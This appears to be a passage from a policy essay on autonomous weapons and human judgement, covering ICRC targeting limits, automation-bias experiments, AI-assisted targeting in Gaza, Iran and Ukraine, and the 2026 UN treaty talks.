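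### The ICRC's proposed limits on targets

The ICRC wants a treaty to take some of these choices away from commanders. It called for limits on what autonomous weapons may attack (ICRC, 2022) and put two proposals to the last session of the UN expert group, which began on 31 August (ICRC, 2026).

The first proposal would ban autonomous weapons that are "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people in any other way. The ICRC argues that a person's legal status can change within seconds and that sensors can't reliably detect the change. A sensor may not distinguish a soldier putting down a rifle to surrender from one about to shoulder it. Even people disagree about what some signs mean: Canada and the United States treat a white flag as a request to negotiate, while France and Belgium treat it as surrender. A swarm that missed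 such signs could leave no survivors, and the law forbids fighting on that basis. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get hold of these weapons.

The second proposal would limit autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, and so exclude a hotel where troops are staying or a bridge they are about to cross. One precedent for treating people and objects differently is the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which doesn't ban mines designed for vehicles.

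Both proposals would permit the valley's launchers as targets. Their crews might still die, because the ban concerns what triggers the weapon, not who is standing nearby. A farm truck that carries rockets at night would not be a permitted target, and the enemy could exploit this by using more farm trucks. The commander could still attack them, but a person would have to select each one, and some would probably get away.

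These two limits deal with mistaken and unlawful strikes. They would not have kept the order from failing, since all nine launchers were military by nature. The ICRC's wider recommendations would have made more difference, because they confine autonomous weapons to places where no civilians are present. That rules them out in an inhabited valley unless somebody removes the inhabitants first, which was the one thing the commander had forbidden. Article 36 warns about such "work-arounds", in which people change the surroundings to suit the weapon. Anyone who stays behind may then have to show that they are not a target, when the attacker should have to show that they are.

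### The comparison with subordinate soldiers

Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that commanders have always had to delegate through imperfect orders. Devitt quotes the Prussian field marshal Moltke, who wrote that no plan of operations extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. She also cites the battle of Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led the British to disaster.

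Rigid instructions can hamper people as much as machines, as they did at Goose Green. Devitt contrasts the plan for that battle with mission command, whose looser orders depend on subordinates who understand the purpose. She expects orders for autonomous machines to instead spell out many more options in advance.

A lieutenant sent into the valley with the same one-line order could ask the commander before leaving whether stopping the rockets matters more than keeping the farmers in the valley. If she saw a family tying mattresses to a car roof, she would understand that the mission was going wrong, even though nobody had told her to look for this, and she could hold off and report back. The munition would respond to the same scene only if someone had foreseen it and written a rule for it.

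The law also treats the lieutenant differently. According to Sari, the British military manual places the duty to take precautions on anyone with discretion over how an attack is carried out, down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. When a commander leaves a choice to a lieutenant, she takes on part of the duty. A munition can't owe a duty, so when a commander leaves the choice to a machine, nobody at the scene is obliged to make it carefully. (When states negotiated the rule in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought that only senior commanders could realistically bear these duties. On that view the contrast would be smaller.)

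Machines have some advantages over soldiers. Soldiers who loot, take revenge for a dead friend or break down doors at night can empty a valley of its residents faster than any munition. They also misunderstand orders, though thirty lieutenants will probably do so in different ways and may correct one another. Thirty munitions with the same software can all make the same mistake on the same night, but the software is easier to correct once someone notices.

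Software may become better at interpreting orders, and Devitt proposes that commanders use simulation to check that a machine interprets its instructions correctly, much like asking a lieutenant to explain her plan before she sets out. But a commander who has trained with the lieutenant also has some idea how she will react to a surprise. A simulation can test only the surprises that someone thought to include.

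The reply is therefore strongest for short missions, because a lieutenant would have little chance to use her judgement in the half hour after a launch. Over a week in the valley, much of her value would come from noticing things the order didn't mention. A commander who would trust her with the valley for a week has no reason to trust a munition for as long, unless somebody is watching the road and can call the munition off.

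## What experiments and recent wars show about human judgement

An operator who watches the road and can call off a munition is a safeguard only if she uses her own judgement. Software may identify what is on the road for her, and people often trust its output. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information contradicts it. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject correct advice from a machine.

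Crews have contributed to deaths both by overruling automated systems that were right and by relying on ones that were wrong. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled it. In 2003 the automated tracking and identification of Patriot missile batteries failed in two accidents that killed three people. The crews' established practice was to leave the automatic settings on.

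### Two early experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), which uses the Patriot accidents as an example, reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from an aircraft's shape whether it was friendly or hostile. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change theirs.

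People who knew least about AI switched their answers about 20 percent of the time after advice from the algorithm. The rate rose to 25 percent among people with a moderate background in AI and fell to 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology and that more knowledge corrects this. However, the differences are modest, and very few people were at the top of the scale. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

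The rate of switching is also an imperfect measure of bias, because it includes switches from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants were right in only 53 percent of the practice rounds, when guessing would have given 50 percent, and people that unsure of themselves can sensibly take advice.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, studied higher-stakes decisions. Participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. They then saw one picture again without its symbol and had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They answered again and decided whether to fire a missile, after a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

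| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

In the second experiment, people who had listened to the robot's objections did worse than chance. The robot's appearance made little difference. People reversed 65.1 percent of the answers that a plain machine disputed in a text box, and 67.9 percent of those that a humanoid disputed with speech and gestures.

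Participants still used some judgement of their own. They were less likely to abandon a correct answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Those who changed their answer had also been less confident at the start. In the first experiment, their initial confidence averaged 49 percent, compared with 66 percent among those who kept theirs.

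The task was really a memory test, and none of the participants was chosen for military experience. They never learned whether they or the robot had been right, so they couldn't easily discover that its advice was worthless. Someone who thinks a robot is right more often than she is should switch when it disagrees. But participants believed this without any evidence, which is worrying. They rated the robot as better at the task than themselves, even though it had told them it could be wrong.

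### Cadets and officers

Soldiers might do better, since they train for such decisions and expect to live with the results. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the aircraft experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier survey who had also been to university.

In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of rounds and the public in 9.0 percent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model predicts that 8.3 percent of cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow it. The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the AI was described as well tested as when it was described as still in training, which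 is reasonable if the description is true.

The researchers suggest that military education explains the difference, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets got 77 percent of practice rounds right, compared with 52 percent for the public, though the model adjusts for that. The public answered in 2022, three years before the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and none of them was tired, frightened or responsible for a real aircraft.

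Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they take as a sign of algorithm aversion. That figure is probably misleading. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds would have come with advice. The researchers counted 516, so they seem to have included nearly all of them. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer, received matching advice from the AI and kept the answer was counted as rejecting the advice. The researchers do acknowledge that people may keep their first answer because they are confident in themselves rather than because they distrust the machine.

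In a smaller Belgian study, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers to act as drone operators and decide whether to attack within either 4 or 15 seconds, with and without AI advice. Participants attacked in 96 percent of the cases where enemies were present and nobody else was at risk, and in 60 percent of those where an attack also endangered civilians or infrastructure. The researchers expected hurried participants to rely more on the AI and to decide differently, but they report no effect of either the advice or the time limit on how often participants attacked.

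On a scale from −100 to 100, the average feeling of responsibility did fall, from 75.2 without AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with 4. These drops are small and self-reported, but they matter because several accounts of meaningful control depend on an operator who feels answerable for the attack.

Software that only labels what is on the screen may have less influence than software that gives an opinion. In 2024 researchers in Canberra tested a commercial system that marks objects as a building, a vehicle or a person. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, reports that the labels made no significant difference to whether people chose to shoot in simple scenes where they trusted their own eyes. The researchers think this should calm some of the fears and some of the hopes about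 such software. The result fits Holbrook's finding that unsure people are the ones who give way, so simple scenes were probably the least likely place to find an effect.

Soldiers' statements about machines are a poor guide to their own behaviour. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study with cadets, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Others called the robot useful for intelligence but not for moral advice. Its recommendations still shifted many of the cadets' choices, and the cadets gave their own reasons for those choices.

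### Less time, less sleep and more reviewers

Time pressure seems to make people rely more on machines, although most of the evidence comes from civilian tasks. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people 2, 5 or 10 seconds to look at a pair of faces before they saw a recognition system's decision. People relied on the system more when they had less time. Salatino and colleagues describe a similar result, in which people assigning unmanned vehicles to missions caught fewer of the software's errors with 12 seconds than with 25.

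*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a study of undersea threat detection, found that cues from a machine did not improve the performance of alert operators. Tired operators who had the cues detected threats as well as before, but they became more confident in their false alarms. A tired analyst using such cues may therefore confidently assure a commander that a target is real when it isn't.

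Armed forces often add reviewers to prevent mistakes. Suppose a reviewer misses a wrong target one time in five. Three reviewers working independently would all miss it less than 1 percent of the time, but if they rely on the same screen, the chance can stay close to 20 percent.

*Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) reports a virtual-reality drone experiment that combined individual answers into simulated teams, which decided by majority vote. In poor visibility, teams of eight were right 99.0 percent of the time when the AI gave correct cues, but 42.6 percent of the time when it gave wrong ones, which was slightly worse than teams of two. Weighting each vote with brain signals recorded before the operator responded raised accuracy with wrong cues to 68.3 percent. Headsets for targeting staff are a long way off, but the result for ordinary voting matters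 now. If all the members of a target board read the same software summary, they may be no better at catching its errors than a single reviewer.

Better software can also make people check less. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Suppose a program is wrong about 4 percent of its targets and staff catch half of the errors, so 2 percent get through. If engineers cut the error rate to 2.5 percent and the staff, who now see very few errors, stop checking, 2.5 percent get through. Cutting the rate to 1 percent would still save lives even if nobody checked, but the officer's approval would then be a formality.

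These experiments mostly test errors of commission, in which somebody follows bad advice from a machine. Errors of omission, in which somebody fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, are harder to test, and the West Point study couldn't measure them. But people who supervise an autonomous weapon are mainly at risk of errors of omission, because their job is to notice when something has gone wrong.

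### Gaza

Israel's Lavender and Gospel are decision-support systems. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group, and Gospel proposes buildings to attack. Most of the public figures about Lavender come from Yuval Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers, speaking anonymously, told him that:

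- Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants;
- a check of several hundred names early in the war had found about 10 percent of them to be wrong;
- officers often gave a name about 20 seconds before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man;
- the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and on occasion more than 100 for a senior commander.

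The Israeli military said it did not use AI to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine every target independently. It also said it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm.

Outside researchers have also questioned the approval times. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting by the Washington Post, write that early accounts of officers having only seconds to decide were "likely incorrect". They think the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required under Israel's rules of engagement. If so, many junior officers would not have been rubber-stamping targets, but the error rate would be the same, and their superiors would have chosen to accept it. Under the formula for setting a threshold, anyone willing to attack a person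 when 90 percent certain that the person is a militant must think that killing the wrong person is at most nine times as bad as killing a militant is good.

Even the 10 percent figure depends on who counts as a militant. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender wrongly marked police officers, civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. In the last case, the software could read the phone's data perfectly and still mark the wrong person.

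Some of the data was out of date within hours. Officers told Abraham that another program alerted them when a man marked as a target entered his family home, where he was easier to find. Sometimes he had left by the time the bomb fell, and it killed his family.

The reported limits could do more harm than either kind of error. If 100 strikes each targeted a supposed junior militant, 10 of the targets were the wrong men, and every strike killed the 15 bystanders that the lower limit allows, 1,510 civilians would die. If perfect identification prevented the 10 mistaken strikes, 1,350 civilians would still die. These figures illustrate what the reported rules permitted, not how many people actually died, since many strikes killed fewer bystanders than the limit and some killed more.

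The reported limits on civilian deaths are better supported than most of the other claims. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on the day of the Hamas attack in October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack, but said it had followed the law. If the reports are right, the Gaza strikes involved misidentification, stale data and very permissive limits on civilian deaths. Better software could have reduced the misidentification and perhaps some of the problems with stale data, but commanders and politicians were responsible for changing the limits.

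### Iran

American forces used the Maven Smart System, the successor to the video-labelling software of 2017, in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It is also a decision-support system, and it combines satellite pictures, surveillance and other intelligence to help staff find and rank targets. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps had earlier used it to do targeting work with 20 people that had required more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that a version that included Anthropic's Claude model suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran.

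On that first day, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 120 children. The Pentagon has investigated but has not published its report, so even the best-supported findings come from officials who described them to journalists.

Their accounts agree that the main error was in the American target database, which still listed the school as a military site. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite pictures taken over several years showed a dividing wall, separate entrances and a playground. An analyst noted changes in 2019, but in a tool that was not linked to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without correcting the record. The database dates from the 1980s and depends heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late.

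It is unknown whether AI put the school on the list. The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which draws on Bloomberg's account of the inquiry, notes that the reporting does not establish that an AI system chose to attack it. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, has said that people made the final decisions about what to strike and when.

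It is also unclear whether anyone carried out target vetting, an optional check on the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Either vetters missed a playground that was visible from space, or somebody decided that a list of that length could go without vetting.

The most important claim about human judgement, though a less certain one, is that Central Command's staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to notice old or inconsistent intelligence. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports this, relaying the Washington Post. Palantir, Maven's maker, says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software failed. If both accounts are true, the staff thought the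 software was checking the records, while the company thought the staff were. The staff would then have made an error of omission, by taking the lack of a warning as reassurance rather than by accepting a bad recommendation. The experiments have hardly tested this kind of error.

Legal responsibility for the strike is still disputed. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States was directly responsible. The US government denies the mission's claims. Iran's embassy in Austria says the mission also found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

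Former officials quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) blame people rather than software. They have a point, because the record was wrong years before Maven used it, and a slower staff with the same database might have bombed the same building. The Chinese embassy in Belgrade was hit in 1999 after a similar failure, without any AI. But speed probably removed chances to find the mistake. One newspaper counted more than 3,000 targets hit by American forces in the first days, and warned in the same report that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded.

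Livingstone also gives Maven's accuracy as roughly 60 percent, which is a reason to worry about other strikes but doesn't explain this one. The attackers hit the building they meant to hit, but because of outdated data they didn't know it was a school. A sharper sensor on the missile would have made no difference unless someone had also programmed the missile to break off when it detected a school. Some targeting experts propose a cheaper remedy, which is to compare each target automatically with public services such as Google Maps and send mismatches to a person. That check might well have saved the school, and AI could do it.

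### Ukraine

Ukraine uses both kinds of software used in the other two wars, as well as weapons that carry out part of an attack themselves. Its Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva are decision-support programs that combine reports from drones and other sensors and recommend how to respond.

Some small attack drones now have terminal guidance, which takes over for the last stretch of the flight. A pilot flies the drone by video, finds a target and marks it on the screen. The drone then steers itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The pilot still chooses the target and the moment to commit, but can't change that choice once the link is gone. Because a person has picked the particular vehicle or soldier, this is not an autonomous weapon as the ICRC understands the term, but it isn't decision support either.

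Jamming is worst near the front line, where drones that a pilot must steer all the way to the target often miss. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS wrote in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. An increase from 15 to 75 percent would reduce the average number of drones needed for each hit from between six and seven to between one and two. These success rates are estimates from the field, and nobody has published a trial comparing drones with and without autonomous guidance against the same targets under the same jamming.

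A Ukrainian drone developer gave Livingstone a lower figure, saying that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of its targets. The two claims may describe different steps. If a drone captured its target 45 percent of the time and then hit 75 percent of those, about a third of flights would succeed, which is still better than Bondar's figure for drones without guidance. Developers and soldiers also have reasons to quote high or low numbers, depending on what they are selling or asking for.

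Researchers disagree about how far Ukraine has gone beyond this. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that drones able to track and attack enemies without human involvement have played a key role in Ukraine's strategy. Such drones would be autonomous weapons if they also selected their own targets. Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington research group, took the opposite view in the title of her 2025 report, *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

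Terminal guidance makes strikes more accurate but does not improve the operator's choice of target. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had deliberately attacked civilians in and around the city of Kherson, and concluded that the killings were crimes against humanity. Russia denies attacking civilians. The operators could see whom they were following on live video, so neither misidentification nor outdated data explains those deaths, and terminal guidance would have made the attacks more accurate.

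## How governments and treaty talks limit autonomous weapons

Different orders, and commanders who enforced them, might have protected the people of Kherson, but better weapon guidance would not have. Governments are responsible for both the orders and the commanders. A government can limit its weapons through its war aims, rules of engagement, policy on what to build, legal reviews and legislature, and by agreeing on limits with other states.

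### How political decisions reach a weapon

Limits on autonomous weapons take effect at different times. For a munition that searches for air-defence radars, government lawyers conduct an early legal review to assess whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. They judge the type of weapon, usually long before anyone launches it, so a munition that passes can still fly over the wrong town. National policy determines how much testing the weapon needs and which officials must approve it.

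Once a war begins, political leaders decide whom to fight and what for. Rules of engagement turn those decisions into permissions, such as where a munition may search and how much civilian harm an officer may risk. Leaders can change these rules faster than the other limits. The New York Times reported that Israel loosened its limits on civilian deaths on the day of the Hamas attack. Leaders can tighten the rules just as quickly, but a new rule won't affect munitions already in the air if nobody can communicate with them.

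Legislatures control autonomous weapons less directly. They can pass laws, withhold money and question officials, but often they only ask questions. In June 2026 the American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about plans to revise the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons. He asked how the department would reduce the risks if the new rules sped up deployment, shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement. Hegseth could revise the rules without satisfying him, and Congress could prevent that only by writing the rules into law or attaching conditions to the budget.

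### The American directive

The 2023 directive on autonomy in weapon systems requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before troops receive them. According to Gallego, the directive's procedures also ensure that weapons work as intended, stay within a geographic area and can be stopped.

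President Trump ordered the revision on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* required the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year because AI is changing so fast. Public reports don't show whether the department met the deadline, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to American policy. Annual reviews should keep the rules current, but each review is also an opportunity to remove safeguards that some people find inconvenient.

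The Pentagon had already changed its targeting doctrine in April, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV carried its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected move from systems in which a person initiates an action ("in the loop") to systems in which AI initiates it and a person monitors ("on the loop"). It also warns that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

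When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official's statement goes further than the directive, which has never required a human in the loop. It is also hard to reconcile with the Phalanx's automatic mode, unless the official didn't count older automation as AI. Outsiders can't check the statement against the doctrine because the latest public edition dates from 2018.

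### Russia, China and Austria

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that bans or restricts particular kinds of weapons. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-generated transcript, records several governments' positions a week after the treaty's expert group finished its work in September 2026.

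Russia said it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and claimed that autonomous weapons could do much to reduce the harm of war. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. A government that regarded a weapon's original programming as sufficient control could accept this position without changing its practices.

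Austria told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control and that differing national interpretations would undermine the law. It wanted states to negotiate a new protocol to the convention that would bind the states that joined the protocol. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening such negotiations, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

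China's position is less clear. It welcomed the experts' report, supported developing rules within the convention and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. But it abstained in October when the General Assembly voted on a call for negotiations. The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* quotes the French researcher Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on China's "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Yet in November China was among the states that supported a new protocol or were open to one, according to a Guardian report relayed by Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*. China could sound open because it could expect others to block a treaty.

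The United States opposes binding rules and prefers guidelines, which it proposed to draft over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Like Russia, it argues that existing law is enough. Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, who chairs the expert group, told Reuters in a report carried by ThePrint that others think new rules must close gaps in accountability, because the law places obligations on states and individuals, not machines.

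The United States, Russia and Austria all accept that people must have some role in directing autonomous weapons. The United States and Russia would let each government decide what that role is, whereas Austria wants a common minimum.

### What the experts agreed in September

The expert group adopted its report on 4 September 2026, and UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. Much of the public explanation of the text comes from the UN's machine transcripts of meetings, which the UN warns are not official records. In den Bosch appears in one transcript to praise a requirement of "controlling human judgment", when he almost certainly said "control and human judgement". The transcripts are therefore more reliable for what changed in the text than for its exact wording.

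The table compares the 18 December draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) with the changes that In den Bosch and the delegations described in the final week.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Changes described in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Mission parameters | The system can't "significantly" modify them without human intervention | "Material" replaces vaguer terms |
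| Choice of targets | A weapon still counts as autonomous if a person sets the target's parameters | The text also mentions a "specific group of targets", which people must determine themselves |
| Applicable law | International law, in particular IHL | International law applicable in armed conflict |
| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" from making or transferring weapons that can't comply with IHL | Paragraph deleted |

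The delegations argued at length about the new word order. Israel said that putting "human" before both "judgement" and "control" invited people to read the phrase as a demand for continuing control while the weapon operates. It thinks people can exercise judgement through design, planning and the decision to activate the weapon. Britain added that some controls are not human, and that the group should consider how armed forces govern a weapon over its whole life. By contrast, Human Rights Watch, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), urged states to keep applying "human" to both judgement and control. Greece preferred the old wording but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control.

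The change makes the phrase looser. A software boundary that keeps a munition inside a valley is a form of control, and people direct the munition when they draw that boundary. But the boundary can't detect families leaving, and whether anyone must watch for that depends on what the text requires after launch.

One proposal in the final week would have required people to "retain the capacity to give effect to that judgment" for as long as the system operates. Singapore objected that this is impossible in air defence, where a missile may arrive within seconds. Singapore was right about a single salvo, but a munition that circles for nine hours gives people time to change their minds. A rule could require that people be able to intervene whenever there is time.

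According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another transcript, the ICRC told the group that IHL requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. For the ICRC, controlling the effects depends on measures that include a human legal assessment, limits on the operation and a means of deactivating the weapon.

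The December draft listed such measures and named four things to limit: the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. In the final week, Portugal, Ireland, Egypt and the ICRC all asked In den Bosch to restore the limit on the number of engagements, so it must have dropped out of his proposals by then. He didn't mention restoring it when he presented a revised draft on 3 September. Without that limit, a commander would lose a pause for checking results. The ICRC also wanted him to restore its limit to military objectives by nature.

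States also disagreed about whether the measures are compulsory. Canada said they were not existing obligations and need not all be applied together. The ICRC replied in effect that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, even if the details vary. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional. Its concern was reasonable, but the December draft was hardly strict, since it said only that states "should" ensure human judgement and control through such measures.

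### Mission parameters and Türkiye's reading

Under the December draft, states were to ensure that a weapon could not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". On 3 September, In den Bosch explained that he now used "material" throughout the text because words such as "substantially" were unhelpfully ambiguous (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

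The word "material" is only a little clearer. Straying 50 metres outside a munition's area is a trivial change in an empty desert but a serious one if there is a hospital just across the line. If a classifier learns to look for tarpaulins, the commander's list of targets still contains only rocket launchers, so a lawyer could argue that no parameter has changed, even though the munition has started attacking hay under tarpaulins. The mention of machine learning in December suggests that the drafters wanted to cover such cases.

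According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Türkiye said shortly before the group adopted the report that it understood the clause to allow autonomous functions, including for self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human has already authorised. It also said that references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and don't require constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use.

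Most of this is compatible with the clause. The drafters wanted to stop a weapon from changing its own instructions, and an autonomous weapon that couldn't act within them would be useless. The danger is how broad the authorised parameters can be. An officer could authorise attacks on any military vehicle within 500 square kilometres for a week, which would satisfy Türkiye's reading even though the officer had directed very little. Only the separate limits on area, duration and targets would prevent that, so it matters whether they are compulsory. Türkiye's statement doesn't bind other governments, but they could cite its interpretation later.

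Türkiye also said that "must" in the text reflects existing obligations and applies to each state only as far as that state is already bound. Türkiye has not joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, so it would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations.

### Who determines the group of targets

The phrase "specific group of targets" affects which weapons the text covers. In den Bosch recorded in the same session that he understood it to mean a group determined by the people who plan, decide on or carry out the attack, for example by identifying a particular enemy formation. Under this reading, a system still counts as a lethal autonomous weapon if those people name only a class of objects and the system selects which ones to attack.

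In the valley with nine rocket launchers, a commander who orders munitions to attack any launcher within 12 square kilometres is clearly using autonomous weapons. If scouts have instead found all nine and the commander orders an attack on that battery, people have determined the group of targets, and one could argue that the attack falls outside the definition. Yet the munitions carry the same software and are just as likely to hit a farm truck.

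In den Bosch partly closed this gap. He said that a system's capabilities are what matter, and that the group had considered and rejected definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function. On that view, munitions that can select launchers on their own fall under the definition whatever the order was. But this is an understanding he read into the record, and a government that wanted to exempt a weapon could still rely on the phrase itself.

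A test based on capability also covers weapons already in service, very probably including the Harpy. IBTimes UK reported that experts see no evidence yet of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use. Those experts must have been using a stricter definition.

### What dropped out

In den Bosch deleted the paragraph on manufacture and transfer because some delegations wouldn't accept "shall", which sounds like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion, and Armenia wanted the text to address the risk of weapons passing into the wrong hands. Without that paragraph, the experts' text gives less guidance on weapons a government builds and sells but never uses.

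The narrower reference to law also gives less support to the argument that human rights law applies during armed conflict, though lawyers can still make that argument. Human Rights Watch, Panama and Bangladesh wanted wording that left room for human rights law, and Shany and Shereshevsky's case for human control relies partly on that law.

Austria later complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Switzerland had called the draft of 3 September a minimum basis for moving forward and warned against weakening it further. The result still has value because Russia, China and the United States all allowed a text that treats control and human judgement as necessary. But the experts' mandate left the nature of any instrument open, so their agreement creates no new obligations.

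### The October vote and the November conference

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations on autonomous weapons. The five votes against came from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons*, 2026). Nine states abstained, including China, Iran and Saudi Arabia. A similar resolution in 2025 asked for less, urging states to complete the experts' text "with a view to future negotiation", according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025).

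In the October count, 92 percent of the states that voted or abstained supported the resolution. But General Assembly resolutions of this kind aren't binding, and talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons work by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision.

The CCW's Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately blocked the agenda. The Straits Times reports that Russia objected to letting observers, including the European Union and civil society groups, take part in the debate. IBTimes UK reports a narrower demand, that observers speak only at the end, and says no other state supported it.

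Campaigners had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). On 21 November, after talking through the night, delegates instead agreed to give the expert group two more years to "elaborate" an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible, while the ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity.

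Counts of the states that want a treaty vary widely, and they measure different things. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the experts' text. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) counted nearly 100 pressing for a binding treaty, while NPR, as reported by IBTimes UK, counted at least 50 that wanted a strict timetable. The sources conflict more seriously over individual governments. NPR lists France and Germany among the states calling for binding rules, but the Guardian, as reported by Antena 3, lists both among those that opposed them. None of these counts should be taken as a forecast of who would sign.

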